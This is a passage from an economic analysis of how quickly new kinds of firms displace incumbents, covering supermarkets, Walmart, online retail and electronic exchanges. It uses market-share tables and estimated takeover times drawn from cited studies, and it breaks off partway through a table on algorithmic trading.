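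Laws hostile to chains don't explain the timing any better. Five years after the peak, Congress passed the Robinson–Patman Act, which limited the discounts large buyers could get. Some states taxed chains earlier, but the five companies' number of shops fell by only 4% between 1932 and 1935, while their share of sales fell by 11%, so most of the loss came from lower sales per shop relative to the market.

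The evidence of saturation is stronger. A&P nearly stopped adding shops after 1925, and its count peaked at 15,700 in 1930. But running out of sites didn't immediately stop the chains from gaining share. Between 1927 and 1930 the five companies' shops increased by 21% and their share of sales by 63%, so their average shop had a much larger share of the market.

The most convincing explanation is that the chains' price advantage shrank. Ellickson reports that it began to narrow in the late 1920s. Perhaps more than 100,000 small grocers had gone out of business, and some of the survivors joined buying groups with independent wholesalers to get discounts. The chains had also begun to compete with one another, and several raised their costs by adding services. Supermarkets then undercut the chains and had 3.2% of grocery sales by 1935. That is close to the 3.6 percentage points the five chains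 had lost since 1931, though no data show that the customers who left the chains went to supermarkets.

### Supermarkets

In 1930 Michael Cullen, an employee of the Kroger chain, proposed a new kind of grocery shop, five to ten times the usual size. It would occupy a cheap building on the edge of town, take only cash and advertise heavily. Customers would fetch their own goods, which clerks did in ordinary chain shops, so sales could grow without adding as many clerks. Kroger was reluctant, so Cullen left and founded King Kullen. Its shops sold more than $1 million of groceries each in 1933. Early supermarkets charged about 13% less than the chains on average.

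Supermarkets depended on developments their founders didn't control. Shoppers needed cars and paved roads to reach stores at the edge of town, and refrigerators to store a week's food. Radio advertising also helped, because it promoted national brands that supermarkets stocked and that chains with their own factories often refused to carry.

| Period | Supermarkets' share of grocery sales | Yearly rise in log-odds |
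|---|---|---|
| 1935–39 | 3.2% to 10.0% | 0.30 |
| 1939–48 | 10.0% to 22.8% | 0.11 |
| 1948–58 | 22.8% to 53.9% | 0.14 |
| 1958–67 | 53.9% to 66.7% | 0.06 |
| 1967–77 | 66.7% to 75.0% | 0.04 |

The log-odds of supermarkets' share of food-store sales rose fastest before the Second World War, when supermarkets were still rare. In percentage points, growth was slow at first and took off after the war, as Ellickson writes. The later flattening is consistent with a ceiling of about 75%. In these figures, a supermarket is a shop with yearly sales above a cutoff, which rises from about $300,000 in 1935 to $2.3 million in 1982, so they may include some large shops that still used clerks. By 1982 supermarkets made three quarters of the sales but were only 14% of food stores.

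### How A&P converted

The big chains had the money and the suppliers to open supermarkets, but they were slow to do so because they feared taking sales from their thousands of small shops. If a new supermarket earned $30,000 a year, a newcomer would keep all of it, but a chain might lose $25,000 of profit at its own shops nearby and still owe rent on them. The chains also had less to gain from supermarkets because a single one could serve as its own warehouse, which removed one of the main advantages of a national network.

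A&P began replacing its small shops with supermarkets in the late 1930s. It cut fewer than a thousand shops in the six years after 1930, then 1,432 in 1937 alone, which left it with 13,314. Shop counts are misleading during such a change because the typical supermarket took in 10 to 20 times as much as a chain's small shop. A company could replace 150 shops with ten supermarkets and keep all its sales.

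By the end of the 1930s, most of the leading chains had at least begun converting to supermarkets, some under a second brand name. But regional and local chains led the supermarket boom. Chains' total share of the grocery trade rose from 34.5% in 1948 to 61.5% in 1982, while the national chains' share fell from 18.7% to 12.2%. Mid-sized companies grew partly by buying other chains. Between 1949 and 1958, 83 companies bought 415 chains with 2,238 stores. Federal regulators discouraged such deals in the 1960s.

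Converting its stores to supermarkets kept A&P in business for decades, but it still lost its lead. According to a City Journal review of Marc Levinson's history of the company, more innovative supermarket chains reduced it to an insolvent regional business after the deaths of the Hartford brothers, who had built it.

### Discount stores

The first discount stores appeared in the 1950s. In the mid-1990s their average markup was 20.9%, compared with 27.9% at ordinary department stores. According to Jia, their sales rose from $12.8 billion in 1960 to $198.7 billion in 1997, in 2004 dollars, while all retail sales rose from $511 billion to $1,313 billion. Their takeover time is 84 years, or 53 if they could never have taken more than 20% of retail. Jia's figures leave out warehouse clubs and supercenters (discount stores that include a full grocery), so they understate the growth of discounting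 in the 1990s.

Large chains took over discounting itself much faster. Companies with at least 25 stores had 41% of discount sales in 1970, and the large chains had about 88% by 1989. That gives an s of 0.12 and a takeover time of 36 years.

At first, existing retailers that moved into discounting expanded faster than new entrants. Kmart and Walmart both opened their first stores in 1962, but Kmart belonged to Kresge, an established chain of variety stores, while Walmart started from scratch. Kmart had more than 2,200 stores by the early 1990s. Yet Walmart overtook it as the largest discounter in 1991, after Kmart had spent years on failed ventures into other kinds of shop.

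### Why Walmart spread outward from its base

Walmart's advantages resembled A&P's. In *The Great A&P Revisited*, Levinson points to Walmart's bargaining power with suppliers, efficient logistics and effort to build a large share of each local market. That effort to build local share affected how fast Walmart could spread. It began near Bentonville, Arkansas, and nearly always opened new stores close to existing ones.

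*The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and Economies of Density* (Holmes 2011) estimated what this strategy was worth. Walmart keeps its delivery costs secret, so Holmes inferred them from the order in which it opened stores. Stores that are close together are cheaper to supply, but they take customers from one another. Holmes first estimated those lost sales, then compared the actual order with alternatives in which pairs of stores swapped opening dates. If Walmart chose well, each swap would have lowered its profit. Many such comparisons together put limits on the value of keeping stores near a distribution center, the warehouse that supplies them.

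Holmes's 2008 working paper estimated that value at $1,780 to $5,190 a year for each mile closer a store was. Lecture slides on the published version, *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and the Economies of Density*, put it at about $3,500. At that rate, moving a store 100 miles closer would save $350,000 a year. Shorter trips for a daily truck, at $1.20 a mile, account for only about $88,000 of this. Holmes attributes much of the rest to faster restocking when demand changes, though the estimate may also include savings in management and advertising.

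As a rough check, Holmes looked at when Walmart opened distribution centers. When it opened, the average center shortened the distances between stores and their nearest centers by a total of 5,809 miles. If a center had a fixed cost of about $18 million a year, Walmart must have valued each mile saved at roughly $3,100 a year, well within the range from the working paper.

Walmart gave up early sales in good locations to keep its network dense. It waited to enter the best markets until its network had reached them, as Holmes explains in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Where does Wal-Mart put new stores?* (2006). National figures therefore combine how fast Walmart took business within a town with how fast it reached new towns. Of the stores Holmes counted in 2005, Walmart had opened 15 in the 1960s, 243 in the 1970s and 1,082 in the 1980s. Holmes took the number of openings each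 year as given, so the study explains where Walmart expanded but not how fast. Holmes suggests that the supply of capital was an important limit.

Walmart also converted its own stores. From 2000 to 2005 it added 1,297 supercenters but opened only 706 new stores, so at least 591 of the supercenters were existing discount stores that added groceries. Walmart had a stronger incentive to convert than A&P had in the 1930s, because a supercenter sold $84.7 million a year on average, compared with $47 million for an ordinary Walmart, and the company had no small grocery shops to lose.

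### What Walmart did to smaller shops

Jia studied 2,065 counties with populations between 5,000 and 64,000. In Jia's model, small discount shops first open without foreseeing the arrival of big chains. Kmart and Walmart then choose their locations, and the small shops decide whether to stay open and others decide whether to enter. Jia fitted the model to data from 1978, before either chain had much presence in these counties, and from 1988 and 1997.

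Between 1988 and 1997 Walmart expanded from 32% of these counties to 48%. The number of discount shops with fewer than 20 employees fell by 693, or about one for every three counties. To isolate Walmart's effect, Jia gave it its 1997 strength in a model and kept everything else as it was in 1988. The number of small shops in the model fell by 380, which is 55% of the actual fall. When Jia instead started from 1997 and returned Walmart to its 1988 strength, the difference was 259 shops, or 37%. Neither figure includes the hardware, clothing and other specialist shops that Walmart may also have forced to close.

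The number of closures understates how much a new competitor has weakened incumbents. In Jia's model for 1988, putting a Walmart in every county that had neither Walmart nor Kmart cuts the number of small shops from 9,261 to 7,173. But only 4,542 of the remaining shops would have earned enough to justify opening. The other 2,631 stay open because their owners have already paid the cost of setting up.

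Studies of employment also disagree about how many jobs incumbents lose. According to a summary by Jarmin and colleagues, Emek Basker found that a new Walmart at first raised retail employment in its county by several hundred jobs, but smaller retailers then closed, reducing the lasting gain to about 50. If so, a survey taken soon after the opening would miss most of the displacement. Neumark, Zhang and Ciccarella (2008), in *The effects of Wal-Mart on local labor markets*, adjusted for Walmart's choice of when and where to open, since job losses could be hidden if Walmart favored growing places. Their working paper estimated that a store reduced the county's retail employment by 2.7%, which would mean that other retailers lost more jobs than Walmart created.

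*Wal-Mart and the Geography of Grocery Retailing* used a store-level census from 1994 to 2006 and found that Walmart's entry affected only grocery shops within about two miles. The stores of larger chains, which had themselves displaced earlier grocers, suffered most, and new firms continued to enter almost as before.

### New shops and old ones

Virtually all of the growth in output per worker in U.S. retail during the 1990s came from productive new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found this in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* by tracking individual shops and separating improvements at surviving shops from the effect of openings and closures.

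In a simple example, ten shops have equal staffs. Eight sell $100,000 of goods per worker and two sell $70,000, for an average of $94,000. If the two weak shops close and a chain opens two branches with staffs of the same size that sell $130,000 per worker, the average rises by 13% to $106,000, although no surviving shop has improved. The branches count as new shops even if the chain is decades old, so the finding doesn't show that new firms drove the change. Much of it came from existing chains growing. In manufacturing, by contrast, Dosi's team found that shifts of workers between firms added little to productivity growth, so factory data can mislead about retail.

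The replacement of single-shop firms was still slow. Jarmin and colleagues report that these firms had 70.4% of retail sales in 1948, 60.2% in 1967 and 39% in 1997. The log-odds of other firms' share rose by 0.024 a year from 1948 to 1967 and by 0.029 a year from 1967 to 1997, so replacement was only slightly faster in the era of Walmart and other big-box chains (those with very large, plain stores) than in the two decades before it. At the average rate for the whole half century, the takeover time is 164 years.

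Chains took so long to displace single shops partly because people kept opening new single shops. Using records of every US retail shop with paid employees from 1976 to 2000, Jarmin's team found that new single shops each year equaled 14.9% of the existing ones, while 15.1% closed. For national chains, openings were 8.8% and closures 6.9%. *The Evolution of National Retail Chains*, a Census Bureau working paper, attributes the chains' growing dominance mainly to the survival of their new stores, not to fewer independents starting up. Openings and closures together cut employment at single-shop firms by 3.0% a year and raised it at national chains by 1.2%. That gap of 4.2 points would give a takeover time of 105 years if nothing else changed the two groups' shares.

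The speed also varied by type of shop. In general merchandise, which includes discount and department stores, the number of counties with at least one single-shop firm fell from 2,835 in 1977 to 2,138 in 2000, while the number with a national chain rose from 2,087 to 2,673. National restaurant chains spread almost as much, from 1,465 counties to 2,010, but independent restaurants disappeared from only seven counties.

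## Online retail

Online orders made up 17.9% of US retail sales in the third quarter of 2026, or $347 billion, up from 0.6% at the end of 1999, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). The Bureau counts a sale as online if the buyer places the order, or agrees on the price and terms, over the internet or a similar network, so a supermarket's web orders count just as Amazon's do. The series therefore measures how far online selling has spread, including among older firms, and overstates how much business has passed to a new kind of firm.

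### The rate in successive periods

The shares below come from FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's copy of the Census series, as it stood in May 2026.

| Period | Online share of retail sales | Yearly change in log-odds (s) | Takeover time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 1999 – Q4 2004 | 0.6% to 2.2% | 0.263 | 17 years |
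| Q4 2004 – Q4 2009 | 2.2% to 4.1% | 0.128 | 34 years |
| Q4 2009 – Q4 2014 | 4.1% to 6.6% | 0.100 | 44 years |
| Q4 2014 – Q4 2019 | 6.6% to 11.2% | 0.116 | 38 years |
| Q4 2019 – Q2 2020 | 11.2% to 16.3% | 0.869 | – |
| Q2 2020 – Q2 2022 | 16.3% to 14.2% | −0.081 | – |
| Q2 2022 – Q1 2026 | 14.2% to 16.9% | 0.055 | 80 years |

The rate in the first row depends heavily on the starting point. Nearly two fifths of the rise came in the first year, and starting the series at the end of 2000 would lower the rate to 0.200. The financial crisis hardly affected the online share. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026) records a 9% fall in online sales in the last quarter of 2008, but the share stayed at 3.6% because other retail sales fell too.

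The table stops in early 2026 because the Census Bureau revised its estimates that November. FRED's August figure for the second-quarter share was 17.1%, but the revised figures imply 17.8%. Placing the new third-quarter figure of 17.9% after the old 17.1% would make three months of growth look like a year's worth. The growth rates in the November release avoid this problem. Online sales rose 10.4% over the year and all other sales about 4.6%, so s was ln(1.104) − ln(1.046), or 0.054.

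### A forecast made in 2010

Suppose two forecasters at the end of 2010 each fitted a straight line by least squares to the quarterly log-odds of the online share of retail sales, assuming that online sales could eventually take the whole market. One used all 45 quarters then available, and the other used only the last 21, starting at the end of 2005.

| | s | Q4 2019 | Q4 2020 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
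| Forecast from 1999–2010 data | 0.166 | 20.1% | 23.0% | 43.7% |
| Forecast from 2005–2010 data | 0.111 | 11.7% | 12.9% | 21.8% |
| Actual share | | 11.2% | 15.0% | 17.9% |

The first forecast was far too high even for 2020, when the pandemic had pushed up the actual share, although its line explains 97% of the variation in the log-odds up to 2010. The line ran above the data at both ends and below them in the middle, and at the end of 2010 it gave 5.3% when the actual share was 4.6%. A forecaster who noticed this pattern in the errors would have given the early years less weight.

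The second forecast was only half a percentage point too high for the end of 2019. It then missed the pandemic jump, and by 2026 it was about four points too high.

### What the pandemic changed

The online share of retail sales rose from 11.9% in the first quarter of 2020 to 16.3% in the second. The Census Bureau (2020) originally put the second-quarter figure at 16.1%. Online sales grew by a third between the two quarters, which accounts for roughly four fifths of the rise in the log-odds of the online share. The rest came from a fall in other retail sales.

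Many of those purchases moved back to shops. In the second quarter of 2022 the online share was 14.2%, slightly below the 14.4% it would have reached had it kept growing at its 2014 to 2019 rate. The pandemic therefore seems to have brought forward about two years of growth without permanently raising the share. By early 2026 the share was 16.9%, compared with the 20.7% it would have reached on the old trend.

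A forecaster who assumed in mid-2020 that the jump was permanent and that growth would continue from there at the old rate would have predicted 27% for early 2026. The national series doesn't show why growth has been slower since 2022. Some kinds of goods may be approaching the limit of how much people will buy online, or shoppers who tried buying other kinds online in 2020 may have decided they preferred shops.

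### Music, books, groceries and cars

The national share averages markets at very different stages. *The Ongoing Evolution of US Retail* (Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2015) fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 11 product categories, using data from 1999 to 2013 and a ceiling of 100%. Seven of the curves appear here, with takeover times calculated from their rates.

| Product | Online share, 2013 | Total sales, 2013 | s | Takeover time | Year the fitted curve reaches 50% |
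|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music and videos | 79.5% | $12 billion | 0.30 | 15 years | 2009 |
| Books and magazines | 44.1% | $24 billion | 0.17 | 26 years | 2015 |
| Computers and software | 32.9% | $62 billion | 0.10 | 44 years | 2017 |
| Electronics and appliances | 18.2% | $103 billion | 0.23 | 19 years | 2017 |
| Clothing and footwear | 14.9% | $291 billion | 0.15 | 29 years | 2024 |
| Drugs, health and beauty | 4.7% | $375 billion | 0.13 | 34 years | 2037 |
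| Food and beverages | 0.9% | $651 billion | 0.17 | 26 years | 2039 |

On these curves, groceries moved online at the same rate as books, but 24 years later. This result is fragile because it extrapolates from a share below 1%, but it shows why a low share is poor evidence of a low rate.

The markets that moved online first were also small. Most music sales were already online in 2013, but Americans spent 55 times as much on groceries, so the two categories together had an online share of only 2.3%. The national online share, which was 5.8% that year, is therefore a poor measure of the danger to a particular kind of shop, such as a record store.

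Franchise laws made it extremely difficult to sell new cars through an online-only business, and dealers in vehicles and parts made only 2.9% of their sales online in 2013. Travel booking isn't in the series because the retail figures cover goods, and an airline ticket is a service.

Hortaçsu and Syverson called their projections highly speculative. When they estimated each product's ceiling from the data, it was typically less than five percentage points above the share already reached, which they considered unrealistically low. They also calculated that if every product projected to pass 50% by 2025 went entirely online, the national online share would still be below 20%. The actual share in 2026 was not far below 20%, even though many people still buy clothes and furniture in shops, so other goods must have contributed more than this extreme case allowed.

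### Which businesses lost customers

Online shopping can also move customers from one physical shop to another. Goldmanis, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2010), in *E-Commerce and the Market Structure of Retail Industries*, model online shopping as making it easier for buyers to search among sellers. A buyer who once visited two car dealers can now compare the prices of twenty before leaving home. High-cost dealers lose those buyers to low-cost ones, even if every sale still takes place at a dealership.

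"E-Commerce and the Market Structure of Retail Industries" tests a model of online retail on US travel agencies, bookshops and new-car dealers. In all three industries, business shifted toward larger firms, and the outlets that disappeared were mainly small. Small bookshops and car dealers closed more often in places where online buying grew fastest, which suggests that local customers had changed how they shopped. Travel agencies instead declined because airlines cut the commissions they paid to agents everywhere as travelers began to buy tickets online. A supplier can speed up a displacement by cutting incumbents' income before most customers have left.

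A more recent study, *Creative Destruction?* (Chava, Oettl and colleagues, 2023), examines 39 fulfillment centers (warehouses that pack and send online orders) that one large online retailer opened from 2010 to 2016. The paper doesn't name the retailer, but it uses data on searches for the retailer's Prime service, so the retailer is probably Amazon. It compares shops in counties that had just gained a center with shops in counties that would gain one later.

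After a center opened, sales at the average shop in its county fell by 4% and employment by 2.1%. The yearly chance that a shop would close rose by three percentage points, from an average of 13.6%. If that increase lasted, half of the shops would close within 3.8 years instead of 4.7. Small and young shops were the most likely to close, and openings of small shops fell by 8.1%.

The retailer did not choose its warehouse locations at random, but several checks support the result. Sales at the affected shops had not been falling beforehand, and the same counties' restaurants, which a parcel warehouse shouldn't affect, lost no sales. The comparison can't capture the whole effect of online shopping, because people in the comparison counties could order from the same website, with a longer wait for delivery.

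In some respects the estimate also looks too large to apply to all of retail. Shops had about 94% of retail sales in 2013. If they lost 4% of those sales to online retail, the online share would jump from 6% to nearly 10%. The study covered only lines of business in which the retailer competed, where more sales were already online and the jump would be smaller.

New warehouse jobs replaced only some of the lost retail jobs. In the working-paper version, Chava and colleagues report a loss of 938 retail jobs per county per quarter, and gains of 256 jobs in transport and warehousing and 143 in food services.

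### The rise of warehouse clubs

Department stores declined as online sales grew, but Hortaçsu and Syverson argue that warehouse clubs and supercenters, such as Costco and the larger Walmarts, had done more than online retailers to reshape retail by 2015. Sales at these stores rose from $40 billion in 1992 to $420 billion in 2013, while sales by online and mail-order firms rose from $35 billion to $348 billion. From 2000 to 2013, Costco added about $50 billion of yearly US sales and Amazon about $38 billion.

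The timing and location of store closures also suggest that the clubs were a cause. Between 2003 and 2013, each additional club or supercenter in a county was associated with a loss of 0.69 department stores, after adjusting for growth in the county's economy and its retail sector. But some of that association may come from conversions, because when Walmart added groceries to a discount store, the official count could lose a department store and gain a supercenter without any store closing.

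The comparison with warehouse clubs applies only to that period, since online retail's share of sales has roughly tripled since 2013. But it shows that a forecaster who attributed all the department stores' losses to online retail would have overestimated how fast online retail was displacing them, and missed a physical competitor that was growing just as fast.

### Online-only firms and converted incumbents

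About 85% of online sales in 2013 came from the electronic shopping and mail-order industry. The other 15% came from businesses that mainly sell in person, including 11% from car and parts dealers. Online-only firms had at most 85% of online sales, because the industry also includes store chains' separately run online divisions and catalog companies that began taking orders on the web.

Catalog companies in the industry probably moved a substantial share of their sales online. Online sales rose from 19% of the industry's total in 2000 to 63% in 2013. Some of the increase came from catalog companies whose customers stopped ordering by phone or post, and some from the growth of firms such as Amazon that had always sold online, but the figures don't separate the two.

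The rate is much lower if the new kind of firm is defined as one that sells at a distance, by catalog or website. Such firms had 7.8% of retail sales in 2013. Assuming total retail sales grew by 3% to 4% a year from 1992, the log-odds of these firms' share rose by 0.07 to 0.08 a year, which gives a takeover time of 53 to 60 years. Online orders, regardless of which firms took them, rose from 0.9% of retail sales in 2000 to 6.4% in 2014. The log-odds of their share rose by 0.144 a year, which gives a takeover time of 30 years.

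The rate for online-only firms since 2013 depends on how much of the later growth went to incumbents. The table starts from the most these firms could have had in 2013 and shows three possible outcomes for early 2026.

| What counts as the new form | Share of retail sales, 2013 | Share, early 2026 | s | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All online sales | 5.8% | 16.9% | 0.095 | 46 years |
| Online-only firms, if they kept 85% of online sales | 4.9% | 14.4% | 0.093 | 47 years |
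| Online-only firms, if they fell to 70% | 4.9% | 11.8% | 0.075 | 58 years |
| Online-only firms, if they fell to 50% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 0.046 | 96 years |

Excluding incumbents barely changes the rate if their share of online sales stays constant, but can halve it if they catch up. Some store-based businesses have recently grown quickly online. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Retail E-Commerce Sales Rise in Q2'25* (2025) reports that online sales of building materials and garden equipment rose 34.7% in one quarter. Sales by nonstore retailers also rose, so this doesn't show which row is closest.

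Online and mail-order firms had 7.8% of retail sales in 2013 but only 2.2% of retail jobs, because they sold $1.17 million of goods per employee, about four times the retail average. If they were truly four times as productive, and retail responded to that advantage as strongly as young high-tech manufacturing did in the 1990s, s would be 0.55 and the takeover time would be eight years. But sales per employee exaggerate the advantage. Parcel carriers do much of the delivery work, and court rulings had long let many online sellers avoid collecting sales tax, which made their prices look lower.

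Average employment per firm in the industry fell from 25.7 people in 1998 to 12.6 in 2012. Hortaçsu and Syverson think the typical firm was more likely a small vendor selling through Amazon's platform than another Amazon. A count of online firms would include each such vendor as an independent competitor, although many reached their customers through Amazon.

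## Electronic exchanges and algorithmic trading firms

A financial exchange can lose its business much faster than a traditional retailer can, because a few hundred professional firms place most of the orders and can send them elsewhere at little cost. Online retailers had to build warehouses and win over millions of shoppers. Between December 1997 and July 1998, an electronic exchange in Frankfurt went from 40% to more than 95% of trading in German government bond futures, taking the business from traders on a London exchange floor. Other changes in finance were slower. The New York Stock Exchange took almost five years to lose two thirds of its share of trading in its own stocks, and corporate bonds still trade mainly through dealers.

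### How people and computers trade

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date. To trade one on the London exchange, LIFFE, a customer phoned a broker, who wrote a ticket and sent it to a booth on the exchange floor. A clerk carried it to a floor trader, who stood in a pit, shouted the order and read other traders' hand signals. Both sides wrote down the trade, and a clearinghouse compared their records at the end of the day. Sarkar and Tozzi (1998), in *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges*, call this method open outcry. Open outcry relied heavily on "locals", floor traders who bought and sold with their own money, which gave customers someone to trade with.

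On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a specialist published the best buying and selling prices for a stock. Specialists had privileges on the floor and owed duties to the market in return. Large investors hired floor brokers. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) gives the example of a pension fund that wants 30,000 IBM shares. Its broker would stand at the IBM post and buy a few at a time to avoid pushing up the price.

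An electronic order book replaces the trading pit with a list of offers that a computer ranks by price and then by time of arrival. Suppose the best offers to sell are 300 shares at $50.02 and 200 at $50.03. An order to buy 400 shares takes 300 at $50.02 and 100 at $50.03, and the computer records both trades immediately.

An automated market maker does the work of a specialist or a local. Its program might offer to buy at $50.00 and sell at $50.02, earning two cents a share if both orders are filled. When prices elsewhere move, it cancels its orders and posts new ones, often within a second. People design the program, but it sets the price and timing of each order. Exchanges and trading firms are separate businesses, so an electronic exchange can take over a market while people still do the trading on it.

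### German bond futures

A group of German banks founded the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in 1990 as an exchange with no trading floor. In November 1990 it began offering a future on the ten-year German government bond, or Bund. LIFFE had traded a Bund future since 1988. DTB became part of Eurex in 1998.

| Period | DTB's share of Bund futures | s | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 – January 1996 | 19% to 25% | 0.08 | 56 years |
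| January 1996 – January 1997 | 25% to 34% | 0.44 | 10 years |
| January – December 1997 | 34% to 40% | 0.28 | 16 years |
| December 1997 – July 1998 | 40% to 95% | 5.7 | 9 months |
| Whole period | 19% to 95% | 0.62 | 7 years |

The 1991 share comes from Sarkar and Tozzi, the two January shares from Callaway's *Is there still life in the Liffe?* (1997), and the last two from Pirrong's *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (2005). A forecaster who extended the 1997 rate would have expected the DTB to reach 95% in late 2009, about eleven years later than it did.

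Experts also expected the floor to last. In September 1997 LIFFE's chief executive, Daniel Hodson, said that open outcry would remain the most liquid and efficient way to trade futures. In January 1998 Sarkar and Tozzi wrote that electronic systems were unlikely to match floor traders' skill with large and complex orders anytime soon. They had some evidence, since firms that traded large blocks complained of higher costs on the DTB. But by April the DTB had 81% of the market (Verity 1998, *Liffe still losing ground to rival*).

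Newspaper accounts disagree about how large LIFFE's share was before it collapsed. *Battle of the bourses* (Callaway 1998) described a fall from 75% to 10% in twelve months, which would give a takeover time of 16 months. The 75% is probably too high, because Callaway had put LIFFE's share at 57% the previous September and Pirrong puts it at about 65% in January 1997.

### Why liquidity attracts liquidity

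A market is liquid if people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Traders who post prices sometimes lose money to people who know more than they do, so they charge everyone a margin to cover those losses. An exchange with many ordinary customers can spread the losses more widely, which keeps the margin small, so customers prefer it. Each customer who leaves a quieter exchange makes trading there more expensive for the rest, which gives them more reason to leave. A market tips when this process moves nearly all trading to one exchange.

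Suppose the liquidity cost of a contract is $1 divided by the exchange's share of trading. Fees and labor add $4 on the floor and $3 on screen. An electronic exchange with 35% of the market then costs $5.86 a contract, compared with $5.54 on the floor, so customers have no reason to switch. If the electronic exchange cuts its fee by $1, the costs become:

| Electronic exchange's share | Cost on screen | Cost on the floor | Saving from trading on screen |
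|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6.00 | $5.33 | −$0.67 |
| 35% | $4.86 | $5.54 | $0.68 |
| 60% | $3.67 | $6.50 | $2.83 |
| 90% | $3.11 | $14.00 | $10.89 |

The fee cut lowers the tipping point from 38% of the market to 29%. An electronic exchange with 35% was below the old tipping point and is above the new one, so a small change in price determines which exchange takes the whole market. The logistic curve assumes a constant s, but here s is negative below the tipping point and grows above it. A log-odds line fitted to the years before the market tips is therefore of little use for predicting the years after.

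### What tipped the Bund market

Pirrong used records of individual trades to estimate how far a large order moved the price on each exchange. For an order of 100 contracts in October 1997, LIFFE was still about $4 a contract cheaper than the DTB, including exchange fees. In November the DTB became cheaper by roughly 15 cents. In January it capped its fees, which made extra trades free for many customers, and its advantage grew to about 50 cents. Its market share rose by 17 percentage points that month. LIFFE did not cut its own fees until late March. Pirrong concludes that a difference of around 3% in total trading costs was enough to shift the market to the DTB, though the method probably overstates the cost differences on large orders.

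An incumbent exchange can lose many customers before the rest notice any difference. The gap between buying and selling prices on LIFFE barely widened until its market share had fallen below a fifth, though large orders began to move its prices more in March 1998, when it still had more than 30% of the market. Pirrong found that a fall in an exchange's daily volume from 200,000 contracts to 120,000 hardly affected liquidity, but a further fall to 40,000 seriously damaged it.

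The DTB needed more than lower costs to reach that point. Its owners, the German banks, sent it their own orders for years while it was less liquid than LIFFE, and German members still accounted for 81% of trading across the whole exchange in 1997. American traders added business after US regulators allowed the DTB to install terminals in the United States in March 1997, and by October the country accounted for about 18% of the DTB's Bund trading.

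The banks had tried to force the change earlier. According to *Why do the LIFFE and DTB bund futures contracts trade at different prices?*, a Bank of England paper, their concerted effort between October 1991 and January 1992 raised the DTB's share above 50% on some days, but the share fell back to about 30% when the effort ended. Pirrong quotes an anonymous former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange as saying of an incumbent facing a rival, "At 45 percent you've already lost." The DTB's experience suggests that a rival has to hold such a share for longer than a few days.

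Eurex failed to repeat its success when it entered the United States in the early 2000s. The Chicago Board of Trade cut its fees just before Eurex began trading US Treasury futures, and Eurex had no group of American banks to send it orders. WatersTechnology's *Eurex US Loses First Round* reports that the Chicago exchange also moved to an electronic platform. Pirrong concludes that trading rarely tips to an entrant, because the entrant needs both a large supply of orders from the start and an incumbent that responds too slowly.

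LIFFE was slow to automate partly because the people who owned and used it had reason to resist. Sarkar and Tozzi note that floor traders often opposed automation at exchanges where they were members, because it made their skills less useful. By June 1998, LIFFE planned to introduce its own electronic system in 1999. An exchange could convert quickly once it decided to. The French futures exchange MATIF introduced electronic trading in April 1998 and closed its floor eight weeks later.

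Worldwide figures hide these sudden changes. Electronic systems' share of futures trading rose from 7% in 1989 to 18% in 1996, which gives an s of 0.15 and a takeover time of 29 years. The average across many contracts can rise steadily even if each contract's electronic share barely changes for years and then jumps within months.

### The New York Stock Exchange

The NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). The log-odds of its rivals' share rose by 0.51 a year, which implies a takeover time of about nine years. The decline then stopped, and the NYSE's share was about 26% in September 2010, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Schapiro Talks About Market Structure, 'Flash Crash'* (2010).

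The rate depends on whether the incumbent is the exchange or its parent company, NYSE Euronext. The parent had acquired two other exchanges since 2005, and the three together had 36.5% of this trading in December 2009. If only firms outside the group count as rivals, s falls to 0.38 and the takeover time rises to 11 years.

Neither figure measures the decline of floor trading, because much of the business the NYSE kept also moved to computers after the exchange began to offer fully automated trading in October 2006. Its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in 2005 to 0.7 seconds in 2009. If floor trading fell from 79% of the market to 5% over the same period, the takeover time would be about five years.

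The starting date also makes the change look faster than it might have been without a legal barrier. Nasdaq-listed stocks had traded electronically for more than a decade, so rival exchanges already had the technology and customers. But they could not compete fully with the NYSE until regulators stopped protecting manual price quotes, under a rule adopted in 2005. As with the plantation after emancipation, a shift that the law had held back then happened within a few years.

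The NYSE's trading volume fell by only about a tenth while its share of trading in its listed stocks collapsed, because the overall market grew. Total daily trading in those stocks rose from 2.1 billion shares in 2005 to 5.9 billion in 2009. Multiplying these totals by the NYSE's share gives about 1.7 billion shares a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009. Workers and managers who looked only at volume would have underestimated how quickly the exchange was losing market share.

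US share trading also spread across many venues instead of concentrating on one. In September 2009 no exchange had more than 19.4% of trading in all US-listed stocks. The exchanges competed with about 32 dark pools, which are private systems that do not publish their best prices, and with more than 200 brokers that filled customers' orders themselves. US rules link these venues, whereas the Bund exchanges had no such link. A broker can see the best published prices in one data feed and route each order to whichever exchange offers them, so customers of a small exchange can still trade with customers elsewhere.

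Trading then moved away from exchanges, but more slowly. Dark pools and brokers that filled orders themselves handled 25.4% of trading in 2009, and all off-exchange trading reached 50.61% in 2025, a majority for the first time, according to Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes*. These shares give an s of 0.07 and a takeover time of 63 years. The NYSE's owner had about 20% of US share trading in 2025, according to SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026).

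### High-frequency trading firms

High-frequency traders use very fast programs to trade large numbers of shares for their own account, and they usually hold few shares at the end of the day. The SEC wrote in 2010 that these firms had largely replaced specialists and other traditional market makers. It also noted that one company could play all these roles at once. So when a specialist firm disappeared from the NYSE's list, its owner may have closed it, sold it or started doing the same work with different technology.

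| Date | What the estimate counts | Share of US share trading |
|---|---|---|
| About 1997 | All algorithmic trading | Near zero |
| 2007 | All algorithmic trading | About 33% |
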